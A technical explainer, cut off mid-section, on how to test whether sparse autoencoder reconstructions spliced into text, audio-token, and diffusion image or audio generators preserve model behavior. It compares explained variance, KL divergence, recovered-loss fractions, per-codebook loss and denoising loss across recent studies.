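# Measuring whether a sparse autoencoder preserves the behavior of an audio or image generator

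## Replacing activations with a reconstruction, and why text models are easy to score

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. They study its activations, which are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer computes and passes to the next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds such a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. If the directions stand for recognizable things (a language, a chord, the sound of a snare drum), researchers can describe the large network's computation in those terms.

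The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so before relying on the description, we have to check whether the missing part mattered. The usual check is to replace the original vector with the rebuilt one, run the rest of the network, and see how its behavior changes. There is a standard way to score this change for networks that generate text, but there are several ways for networks that generate sound or images, and all of them have weaknesses. Most of the difference comes from a few convenient facts about text models, so the text case comes first.

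### The autoencoder and the splice

Call the activation x, a vector of n numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual equations for the two halves of an SAE, the encoder and the decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros. The sparse code f(x) has many more entries than x, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its entry, plus a constant. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 directions and aimed for 80 or 160 active ones at a time.

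Training adjusts the weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the code's entries, and λ sets how strongly this term pushes them towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of the code. Neither version of the loss depends on what the large network then does with x̂.

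That gap is the reason for the replacement test, or splice. It goes like this:

1. Run the original model on an input up to one chosen site, say the output of layer 12, and take the activation x at every position.
2. Pass each x through the SAE to get x̂.
3. Throw x away and put x̂ in its place.
4. Let the remaining layers run on x̂ and record the output.

The spliced model is the generator running with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. Fidelity is how closely its behavior matches the original model's, not how good its output is, so a spliced music generator that produced nicer tunes than the original would be unfaithful.

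Steering is easy to confuse with splicing. In a steering experiment, researchers turn one direction up or down and look for a change in the output. They often leave the reconstruction error x − x̂ in place, so the network keeps everything the SAE failed to capture. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* when they edited features to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are". A successful edit of this kind is evidence about the edited direction, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model would still work with the reconstruction alone.

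### Why explained variance does not settle it

There is a cheaper check that needs no splice at all. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E means an average over the data. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0.

The formula weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but later layers need not weight directions the same way. For a small error e = x̂ − x, the change in the output distribution is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each direction. Squared error is eᵀe, which is proportional to this change only if the output is equally sensitive in all directions. Suppose 99% of the variation in a music model's activations follows loudness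 and 1% follows whether the piece is in a major or a minor key. An SAE that loses the major/minor distinction completely can still explain 99% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan found more extreme cases in real models. Many language models have massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, and these can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds 99.89% of the variance. An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so its errors elsewhere barely affect the total. Here the SAE misses 33% of the remaining 0.11%, which leaves only about 0.04% of the total variance unexplained. The table gives some of their figures. Its last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises under the splice, in nats (explained below).

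| SAE trained on | Explained variance | Explained outside the top direction | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, top direction handled separately | 99.98% | 78.2% | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 88.7% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

The Gemma SAE has by far the lowest explained variance here, but it does less damage to the model than the standard Qwen SAE, which explains almost all of the variance. Comparisons between different models are a bit loose, since a nat may not mean the same thing in each, but the two Qwen rows are for the same model. For the second row, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. Explained variance changed by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the damage fell by 44%.

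Leaving the dominant direction out of the calculation helps but doesn't fix the measure. Pythia-70M has the best figure in the third column and the worst in the fourth. He et al. found a similar mismatch. When they increased the number of active directions, the spliced model's loss generally improved, but explained variance barely changed.

The problem also occurs in image models. In DINOv2, a network that analyzes images, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside the top direction. This suggests that image generators could have the same problem, but doesn't show that they do, because DINOv2 doesn't generate images.

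### Scoring a spliced text model

A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The next-token loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The simplest fidelity score is the rise in this loss when the spliced model processes the same text. If the loss rises by 0.2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true tokens falls to e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 times its original value.

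Strictly, though, the rise in loss compares how *good* two models are, and two models can be equally good while predicting different things. Suppose the original model gives two candidate tokens 0.5 each and the spliced model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. If the text continues with the first token, the loss at that position drops by 0.34 nats, and the splice looks like an improvement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't have this flaw. It compares the two output distributions directly, whatever came next in the text:

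KL = Σ p_original · log(p_original / p_spliced)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. In the example it is 0.087 nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues reported both measures, and for the question of fidelity KL is the better one.

Either number on its own is hard to judge. Is 0.2 nats a lot? The common answer is to put the rise on a scale that runs from deleting the activations to leaving them intact. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the procedure as three passes over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the reconstruction, and one with zeros at the site. The recovered fraction is then

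(L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

"Ablated" here means deleted. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the reconstruction matches the original model's loss, 0 means it is no better than replacing the activations with zeros, and a negative score means it is worse.

Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats for the original model, 3.2 with the reconstruction spliced in, and 10.8 with the activations set to zero. The recovered fraction is the share of the loss added by zeroing that the reconstruction avoids, here 7.6/7.8, or 97%. That looks nearly perfect and obscures the 0.2-nat increase, because the zeroed baseline is so poor. The later layers never received an all-zero vector in training, so their output is close to garbage, and almost any reconstruction does much better.

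Gao and colleagues made this objection in 2024. Their SAE with 16 million directions, spliced into GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this scale, but the spliced model's loss was what one would expect from a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, still uses the zero-ablation formula, though it calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an SAE. Delisle and Tan, and He and colleagues, report the change in loss instead.

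Another possible baseline is mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average activation over a dataset. This gives the later layers an input much closer to what they normally receive than zeros would. If it brought the ablated loss in the invented example down to 5.0, the same SAE with the same 0.2-nat rise would score 90%. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports scores from both baselines for a series of SAEs. The smallest one on GPT-2 scores 0.915 measured from zeros and 0.876 measured from the mean, and one on Gemma 2 2B scores 0.983 and 0.980. The spliced loss is the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the baseline. The scores imply that replacing activations with their mean raised the loss about 70% as much as replacing them with zeros in GPT-2, and roughly 85% as much in Gemma. A recovered fraction is therefore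 not usable without its baseline, and it's best to report the rise in nats next to it.

A good splice score, even an accurate one, is evidence that the reconstruction keeps what the model needs for its predictions, but the claim that the SAE has found the model's own concepts needs separate evidence. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference in recovered loss, yet only 2% of its features strictly matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that cross-entropy and KL scores got only modestly worse when part of the SAE was frozen at random values, so that the encoder or the decoder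 learned nothing.

### What makes the text measure clean

Even without a stated baseline, three properties make the rise in next-token loss an unusually good measure.

It is the training objective. Training shaped the whole network to lower this one number, so a reconstruction that loses anything the network uses for prediction should push the number up. (This is already a little less true of chat models. He and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and scored them on educational web text, which is close to what such models train on first and further from what they train on last.)

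Scoring a text model this way needs no sampling, because the researcher supplies the true preceding text at every position. The same text gives the same score each time, apart from rounding, and an error at one token doesn't change the text used to predict later tokens. However, the test doesn't cover errors that build up when a spliced model continues from its own output.

The model also outputs its entire distribution over the next token, so we can read off the probability that the spliced model writes "dog" after "the" instead of estimating it from thousands of samples. Without this distribution, the KL divergence would be hard or impossible to compute.

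The tokens don't have to be words. *ProtSAE* (2025) applies the same recovered fraction to protein language models, which model sequences of amino acids. The measure might therefore work for sound too, and it mostly does for one kind of audio generator.

### The two designs of audio generator

Raw audio is awkward to generate directly because each second contains tens of thousands of numbers. Most generators therefore produce a compressed version, which a decoder turns back into sound. The two main designs differ in what the compressed version looks like.

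In the first, a neural audio compressor, or codec, turns sound into a sequence of discrete symbols called codec tokens. The generator predicts these tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, and the codec's decoder turns the sequence into a waveform. Formally, this setup keeps all three properties. The generator is trained on next-token loss, the researcher can supply the true preceding tokens from a real recording, and the generator outputs a probability for each possible token. But these probabilities are for tokens rather than sounds, and the loss is measured before the decoder runs.

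In the second design, latent diffusion, the compressed version is a grid of continuous numbers. Generation starts from pure noise, and the network removes the noise step by step, often over dozens of passes, until a decoder can turn the result into sound. Many image generators work the same way with a different decoder. The first two properties still hold in altered form. The training objective is a denoising loss, the squared error of the network's noise prediction, and a researcher can compute it without generating anything by adding a known amount of noise to a real clip and running a single pass. The third property no longer holds, because each pass outputs one best guess and no probabilities. The model does have a distribution over finished clips, but it emerges only from the whole chain of passes, so researchers can't read it off directly as they can a text model's probability for "dog".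 Splicing in the reconstruction is also more disruptive here, because it happens at every step and each step starts from the previous step's output.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained on both kinds of compressed audio: the continuous space that the generators Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm use, and the latent spaces of two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer. These SAEs reconstruct the compressor's output. Replacing that output with a reconstruction would test how well the SAE preserves the compressed audio, not whether the layers inside a generator can run on reconstructed activations.

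### Matching each output, or matching the set

Once there is no full distribution to compare, researchers have to compare outputs, and then "behaves the same" splits into two claims.

Sample-level fidelity means each output of the spliced model matches the original model's output for the same prompt and random seed (the number that fixes all the random draws). For example, if the original model produces a falling four-note phrase in C minor from the prompt "slow solo piano" and seed 17, a spliced model with sample-level fidelity produces that phrase too. It also matches the original on other prompts and seeds.

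Distribution-level fidelity means that the spliced model's outputs, as a set, have the same statistics as the original model's. For example, when each model generates a thousand clips for "slow solo piano", the spliced model passes if both sets have the same proportion of clips in a minor key and the same distributions of tempo, recording noise and any other property of interest. It passes even if a particular seed now produces a different piece. Measures of this kind, such as the Fréchet Audio Distance, compare the two sets without pairing individual clips.

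Text researchers could mostly ignore the difference between preserving the output for each seed and preserving the overall distribution of outputs, because KL divergence covers both. If the divergence is zero after every possible preceding text, the two models write identical passages when given the same random draws, so their distributions over passages also match. When it isn't zero, the divergence between those distributions equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over passages that the original model writes. Researchers normally use ordinary text from a corpus instead, which makes the sum only an approximation. The same rule applies to the tokens of a codec-token generator. A latent-diffusion generator has no token probabilities, so this sum can't convert a small error in its denoising predictions into a distance between distributions of finished clips.

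## Next-token loss in generators that write audio codec tokens

MusicGen, Meta's text-to-music model, predicts codec tokens. Text-to-speech systems such as CosyVoice3 take the text as a prompt and then predict speech tokens. Both kinds of model have a next-token loss, so they can be tested the same way as text models, by giving the model a real recording, replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measuring how much the loss rises. The increase is easy to measure but harder to interpret than for text, because people don't hear audio one token at a time.

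### Four tokens per frame

A codec's encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors, written z in *LLM-Codec* (2026), and its quantizer replaces each vector with discrete symbols. EnCodec, the codec inside MusicGen, uses residual vector quantization to give each short frame of sound several symbols. The quantizer finds the entry closest to z in a codebook, which is a list of stored vectors. It subtracts that entry from z, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second codebook, and so on. The first codebook therefore gives a rough version of the sound, and the later ones add increasingly fine corrections.

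MusicGen uses four codebooks of 2,048 entries each, at 50 frames per second, so a 30-second clip becomes a grid of 1,500 frames by four codebooks, or 6,000 tokens. At each step the model outputs four probability distributions, one per codebook. It staggers the codebooks by one step each, so by the time it predicts the second token of a frame, it already has the first. The loss for codebook k is

L_k = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(c_t,k | all tokens from earlier steps)

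where c_t,k is the true token of codebook k at frame t, and T is the number of frames. To score a splice:

1. Encode a set of recordings with the generator's own codec.
2. Run the original model over the tokens and compute the four losses, leaving out the blank positions that the staggering creates at the edges.
3. Run the spliced model over the same tokens and compute the four losses again.
4. Subtract, codebook by codebook.

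Given the earlier steps, the model's four predictions at one step are independent of each other, so their losses add up to the loss per frame. The KL divergences between the original and spliced predictions add up in the same way.

A model that assigned equal probability to all 2,048 tokens would have a loss of ln 2048, or about 7.6 nats, in every codebook. This is a useful reference point, but confident wrong predictions can push the loss higher. A model that assigned probabilities based only on how common each token is would have a somewhat lower loss.

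Why not just average over the codebooks? MusicGen has a single activation vector per step at any given site, and all four predictions depend on it. An SAE with a limited number of active directions may keep what the coarse codebook needs and lose what the fine ones need, or the other way round. Here are two invented splices, with losses in nats:

| Codebook | Original model | Splice A | Splice B |
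|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarsest) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 (finest) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Splices A and B both raise the average loss by 0.2 nats. But splice A damages the predictions for the rough shape of the sound, so it will probably change the music, while splice B may only change some of the texture. Rescaling the losses against a uniform guess doesn't help, because it would make B look worse. The model loses 17% of its advantage over that guess in codebook 1 with splice A, and about half of its advantage in codebook 4 with splice B. Reporting the rise in loss for each of the four codebooks avoids choosing weights that nobody has justified.

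CosyVoice3 avoids this problem because it writes a single stream of 25 speech tokens per second, but the next-token loss covers only the first of its three stages. A second generator takes the speech tokens and fills in the acoustic detail by a process related to diffusion, and another network then produces the waveform. The loss also has to leave out the text positions, since the model is meant to generate the speech.

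### When token errors and audible errors come apart

A sentence normally gives the same text tokens wherever it appears, but codec tokens are less stable because the encoder computes each frame's tokens partly from the surrounding sound. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in speech in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*. They encoded whole recordings, then cut out 0.2-second slices and encoded them separately, and counted how often the two sets of tokens agreed for the same stretch of sound.

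With EnCodec, 61% of the tokens agreed in the first three codebooks. The published averages over six, eight and eleven codebooks imply that agreement fell to about 33% in codebooks 4 to 6, 20% in codebooks 7 and 8, and 12% in codebooks 9 to 11. Yet Liu and colleagues describe the decoded versions as hard to tell apart by ear. (MusicGen uses a different version of EnCodec with only four codebooks, so the exact percentages needn't apply to it.)

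This makes a difference in nats a poor guide to the audible difference. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of two tokens that decode to the same sound, and the spliced model gives them 0.7 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats, even though the change is inaudible. Now suppose a token that produces a click has a probability of 0.001 in the original model and 0.02 in the spliced one, with the other probabilities shrinking in proportion. At 50 frames per second, the clicks go from one every 20 seconds to one every second, but the divergence is only 0.016 nats.

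Codec designers have been working on the instability mainly because it makes generators harder to train. Liu and colleagues trained a codec to produce the same tokens with and without the surrounding sound, and got 71% agreement over eight codebooks, compared with 40% for EnCodec. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) adds a training term that favors tokens a language model can predict from earlier ones. Changes like these should also make the tokens better suited to scoring. But they change the next-token loss independently of the SAE, so a rise of 0.2 nats in one generator can't be compared with the same rise in another that uses a different codec.

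### What happens when the model runs on its own tokens

As with text, scoring on the true preceding tokens misses the errors that build up when a spliced model continues from its own output.

In *When Noise Lowers The Loss*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) measured the loss of the unmodified MusicGen model on 15-second clips in which white noise replaced 0.1 to 4 seconds of the music, starting at the 5-second mark. The loss jumped for about 100 milliseconds (five frames) when the noise began, then dropped and stayed low until the noise ended, because steady noise is easier to predict than music. The predictions remained unstable after the noise ended. Longer noise meant a lower loss over the whole clip for four versions of MusicGen on three sets of music.

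The experiment changed the music rather than the model, so it doesn't discredit the rise in loss as a measure of fidelity when a spliced model is tested on unchanged music. But it does rule out letting the spliced model generate freely and scoring the output by the original model's loss, because a spliced model that had collapsed into a steady hiss might score very well. The instability after the noise also suggests that once a spliced model has generated a few odd tokens, its later predictions may be worse than the test on real recordings would indicate.

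Li and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within segments of up to 4 seconds. Shuffling within long segments destroyed the musical order but left the overall loss almost unchanged. Most of the loss apparently depends on the very recent past. If so, an SAE could discard much of the model's information about the form of a piece, such as when the chorus last occurred, with little increase in loss.

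Researchers can close part of this gap by letting the original model generate the clips and then running both models over those tokens. As with text, the per-token KL divergences then add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions of whole clips. This requires plain sampling, but users of MusicGen often restrict each choice to the most likely tokens, which changes both distributions. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over the 6,000 tokens of a 30-second clip. The sum captures drift, but it still has the problem with duplicate tokens, and much of the 60 nats could be inaudible.

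### What the SAE studies measured

Even with these flaws, a spliced loss for each codebook would be useful and would take little compute. Three studies that trained SAEs inside such generators don't report one. Their evidence comes mostly from steering, and they differ in how they handle the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained SAEs on five layers each of a small and a large MusicGen, using about 160,000 music clips without text prompts. The SAEs had 32 or 100 active directions. The paper doesn't give their reconstruction error. To steer, Singh and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the original activation:

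x′ = x + αβd

where β is the feature's largest activation and α is the steering strength. At strength zero this is simply the original model, and at any other strength the unreconstructed part of x is still there. Between 15% and 35% of the features in each SAE they tested brought the output closer to the clips that activate the feature most. In a listening test with some of the most steerable features, participants picked the steered clip as the match for its target in 66 of 100 trials, against 17 for the unsteered clip and 17 for one steered in a random direction.

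That is good evidence about the steered directions but, as with text models, it doesn't show whether MusicGen could run on the reconstruction alone. *Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* divides MusicGen's activations into a part for the musical work and a part for its performance. It relies on similar evidence from probes, galleries of examples and steering.

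For speech, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) do report how well their SAEs reconstruct activations, in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 directions, about 50 of them active per token, on the language model inside CosyVoice3, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Explained variance was 0.97 to 0.99 in layers 0 to 8, fell to 0.82 at layer 20, and recovered to 0.945 at layer 23, the last layer. They also scored text and speech positions separately, each against its own average, so that distinguishing text from speech would not raise the score. Speech and text scored about the same in the early layers, with speech slightly ahead at layer 4, but speech was 0.08 behind at layer 20.

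The early figures may overstate how well the SAEs rebuild activations. If this version of Qwen2.5 has a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in a larger version, an SAE could score 0.99 and still make large errors in every other direction. Layer 20 is more interesting because Koriagin and colleagues chose it for their steering experiments, and because the SAEs rebuild speech worst there, relative to text.

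Their steering method differs from Singh's. At each speech position, their code encodes the activation with the sparse autoencoder, shifts the chosen features, decodes them, and replaces the original activation with the result, without adding back the reconstruction error. With a shift of zero, this is the same splice as in the text-model test, limited to speech positions. Every steered clip in the study therefore came from a spliced model.

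The paper doesn't make clear what "baseline" means. It could be the model with the SAE attached and a steering shift of zero, or the model with no SAE attached. In the first case, the baseline figures describe the spliced model, and the original model's figures are missing. In the second, each comparison with the baseline mixes the effect of steering with the effect of the splice. Running both would resolve both problems, and comparing them would give a small fidelity test without further runs.

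Some of the results don't depend on the answer. A classifier's probability that the voice was male went from 0.944 with one feature turned down to 0.063 with it turned up. Speech time went from 10.57 seconds with another feature turned down to 2.75 seconds with it turned up. Both measurements in each comparison include the splice, so the splice alone can't explain the difference. The laughter result is less secure because it compares a baseline probability of 0.015 with 0.791 under steering, although a bad reconstruction is unlikely to produce laughter. Koriagin and colleagues also say that the change in speech rate preserved the spoken content. If so, the model can still produce the right words with the reconstruction in place at layer 20, which is encouraging but far from matching the original model.

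The third study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, has a similar ambiguity in its equations. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on layer 16 of the language model in IndexTTS2, another text-to-speech system, using 56,000 generated utterances that covered 400 texts in seven emotions and 20 voices. They then looked for features that were active in emotional speech but inactive in neutral speech with the same text and voice, and turned six of them up or down together.

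Du and colleagues first give a formula that rebuilds the activation from the altered code, which discards the reconstruction error. They then give an approximation that adds the chosen directions to the original activation, which keeps the error. The two results differ by exactly this error, whose normalized value is 0.129, so about 13% of the squared length of a typical centered activation is missing from the reconstruction. The paper plots several effects relative to a "zero-scale" baseline, which is a spliced model under the first formula and the original model under the approximation. It also reports low word error rates for steered speech (0.3% for anger, for example), which would be evidence that the words survive a splice only if the first formula was used.

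Du and colleagues also tried a larger SAE, with 10,240 features instead of 4,096. It reconstructed the activations better, but the features related to emotion became more fragmented, so they kept the smaller one. That is reasonable for a tool that controls emotion, but measuring the next-token loss with each SAE spliced into the generator would have shown how much the choice worsened next-token prediction.

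Du and colleagues describe IndexTTS2 as having a later acoustic stage that depends on the language model's choice of tokens and also receives the model's internal vectors. A bad reconstruction can therefore change the sound without changing any tokens. Next-token loss doesn't measure this effect, so a proper test would have to include the output of the acoustic stage.

### Does token loss track what listeners prefer?

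Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, come closest to testing whether a given rise in loss, in nats, predicts a given drop in listeners' ratings. They ran MusicGen over about 241 hours of generated music from five collections with human ratings, recorded the loss in each of the four codebooks at every frame, and trained small networks to predict the ratings.

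A clip's average loss barely predicted its ratings. Predictions based on it correlated with the ratings at −0.08 across all five collections together, and at between −0.30 and 0.24 within individual collections. When the network received the whole loss curve instead of the average, the correlation rose to 0.64. So the loss carries information about quality, mostly in how it changes over time.

Part of the reason is that good music should be a little surprising. Li and colleagues compared the loss with the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are. If the model had generated the music by plain sampling, the two would be equal on average. On 270 clips from one collection, loss minus entropy correlated with the ratings at +0.30, so listeners tended to prefer clips that were harder to predict than the model's entropy implied. Confident wrong predictions were associated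 with lower ratings (−0.18) and uncertain wrong predictions with higher ones (+0.29), so the same loss at a given frame can be a good or bad sign depending on how confident the model was.

None of this involved a splice, and ratings measure quality, not fidelity. If a splice raises the loss by 0.2 nats, that is still a valid comparison between two models on the same music. But the ratings study undermines the inference that the music got slightly worse.

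The study's strongest single predictor of ratings was the sparse code from one of Singh and colleagues' SAEs, on layer 12 of the small MusicGen, with a correlation of 0.73. Before labeling features, Singh and colleagues kept only those active in between 1% and 25% of clips. According to their published counts, no features from SAEs of this size at this layer passed that filter. The information about ratings must therefore be in features they set aside as too common or too rare to interpret. A splice uses every feature, including these, so a good spliced loss could depend largely on features that nobody has labeled.

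The ratings study doesn't compare the SAE with the raw activations, so it can't show how much information about quality the SAE lost. But it does suggest that plotting the rise in loss frame by frame for each codebook is a better way to report a spliced loss than averaging over time. The plot would distinguish a splice that adds a little loss to every frame from one that leaves most frames unchanged and fails whenever a new note starts.

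## Denoising loss in latent-diffusion generators

For a latent-diffusion generator such as Stable Audio Open, the natural counterpart of next-token loss is the denoising loss. But comparing this loss with and without the SAE is less informative than the same comparison for text models. Much of the loss can be noise that no model could predict, and splicing in the SAE can lower the loss while changing the model's predictions. Directly comparing the predictions with and without the SAE avoids both problems.

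The experiments below used image and text generators, so their numbers needn't carry over to sound.

### Adding noise to a real clip

Let z₀ be the compressed version of a real clip, or its latent, which is the grid of numbers that the generator's encoder produces. The noised version at noise level t is

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

where ε is a grid of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, so z_t goes from almost the original clip to almost pure noise. The network receives z_t, the noise level and the prompt c, and predicts ε. The denoising loss at level t is

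L_t = E‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

To score a splice:

1. Encode a set of real clips that the SAE's training data didn't include.
2. For each clip, draw ε and build z_t at a range of noise levels.
3. Run the original model on every z_t and record the squared error.
4. Run the spliced model on the same z_t, with the same prompt and the same ε.
5. Subtract, one noise level at a time.

Reusing ε matters because the loss varies between draws, and with separate draws this variation could hide a small effect of the SAE.

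Some networks predict the clean latent or a "velocity" (a mixture of latent and noise) instead of ε. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the losses for these targets differ only by a factor that depends on the noise level. The same test therefore works for all of them, but the factor affects averages over noise levels.

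The recovered fraction can also be used here, with the denoising loss in place of the next-token loss. The baseline needs extra care because SAEs for diffusion models often reconstruct only the update that a block adds to its input, not the whole activation. Setting that update to zero skips the block, which may raise the loss only a little. In that case, even a decent SAE will get a low recovered fraction.

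### What the image studies measured

In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) ran the replacement test on PixArt-α, an image generator whose denoising network is a stack of 28 transformer blocks. They trained a separate SAE for each block on 80,000 captioned images. In the main version, each SAE has 73,728 directions. Activations differ between nearly pure noise and nearly clean images, so each SAE first rescales and shifts its input by amounts that depend on the noise level.

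Averaged over the 28 blocks, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was 0.972 on the training data and 0.964 on 500 other images. The mean squared error was 0.0025 on the training data and 0.0102 on the other images, so the paper's highlighted error "reaching the order of 10⁻³" applies only to the training data. For a single vector, a cosine of 0.964 means that the reconstruction misses about 7% of the activation's squared length even after the best possible rescaling. The SAEs could also use many directions at once. The paper gives their sparsity as 5%, and if this is the share of directions active at once, each reconstruction used about 3,700 of them. In their language-model SAEs, He and colleagues aimed for 80 or 160.

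Huang and colleagues then replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and computed the denoising loss. They describe this loss as comparable to the original model's and lower than the loss with other kinds of SAE. The 2025 preprint of *TIDE* makes the same comparison but calls the results state-of-the-art, while the 2026 conference version calls them "advanced". The evidence is a pair of curves of loss against reconstruction quality. The curves don't separate noise levels, so a substitution that severely damaged only the noisiest steps could look the same as one that slightly damaged every step.

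The 2026 version also evaluates finished images. Its measures include the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the image counterpart of the Fréchet Audio Distance. FID here compares generated images with real photographs (lower is better). Another measure scores how well images match complicated prompts (higher is better).

| SAE inserted in PixArt-α | FID | Match with complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
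| None | 7.30 | 0.412 |
| TIDE, block 4 | 10.49 | 0.141 |
| TIDE, block 10 | 8.92 | 0.244 |
| TIDE, block 27 | 7.64 | 0.352 |
| TIDE, block 28 | 7.34 | 0.349 |
| SAE without the noise-level adjustment, block 27 | 7.34 | 0.382 |

At block 4, the match with complex prompts fell by about two thirds. Averaging over blocks, or saying only that the loss is comparable, can hide this kind of damage. Good results are easiest to get at block 28, the end of the network, because errors there pass through no further blocks, whereas errors at block 4 pass through 24. According to the paper's text, FID rises least at block 27, but its own table shows a smaller rise at block 28. The simpler SAE also does better than TIDE at block 27 on both measures.

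Huang and colleagues repeated the image tests on two other generators, SDXL and FLUX-dev. On FLUX-dev, FID rose by only 0.04, but the color accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.549. They describe the prompt scores on these two models as close to the baseline or slightly better, but in their table all six scores are lower for both models. TIDE does not show how the loss changes at each noise level, how far the spliced model's predictions are from the original's, or whether the same seed still gives the same picture.

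Other SAE studies of image generators rely on reconstruction scores and steering. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step generation. Much of each activation can be predicted from the previous one, so they trained an SAE on the first activation and what remained of each later activation after subtracting a linear prediction from the one before. They compared it with an ordinary SAE trained on the six unmodified activations.

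The ordinary SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, and the new one explained 47%. The new SAE explained more of the unpredicted changes between steps, at 31% compared with 18% for the ordinary SAE. Over the last transition, the ordinary SAE explained 57% of the variance in the activation but only 3% of the unpredicted change. A fairly high explained variance can therefore come almost entirely from content that the network carries over from earlier steps.

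Yeung and colleagues mainly tested the SAEs by training a classifier to identify, from the sparse code, when the prompt changed partway through generation. The classifier picked the correct time out of four in 45% of cases with the new SAE and 31% with the ordinary one, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers also steered images by adding directions to the original activations. They did not replace activations with SAE reconstructions or measure denoising loss, so the study doesn't show which SAE Stable Diffusion would run better with.

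The same question applies to *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026), which trained one SAE for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. With 20 active directions, the SAE explained about 60% of the variance in the blocks' updates. Using it to suppress nudity reduced the number of images with detected nudity from 59 to 1 on a set of 142 prompts. But the method subtracts chosen directions from the block's original output, which leaves the other 40% of the variance in place, while splicing in the SAE's reconstruction would remove it. *CASL* (2026), which trains an SAE on the bottleneck layer of an image generator, also scores reconstruction by squared error and cosine similarity.

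The objection to squared error in text models also applies to these scores. According to Lei and Yao, the rest of the network can enlarge, shrink or transform a direction in the activations before it affects the predicted noise. The sampler, which removes the noise step by step, uses only that prediction from the network.

### A splice that lowers the loss

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) found cases where inserting an SAE lowered the loss. It tested Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two diffusion language models that start from fully masked text and fill in the tokens over several passes. The corruption is masking instead of Gaussian noise, and the loss is the cross-entropy of the true tokens at the masked positions. The test otherwise has the same form. It masks part of a real text, runs the original and spliced models on the same masked text, and subtracts the losses.

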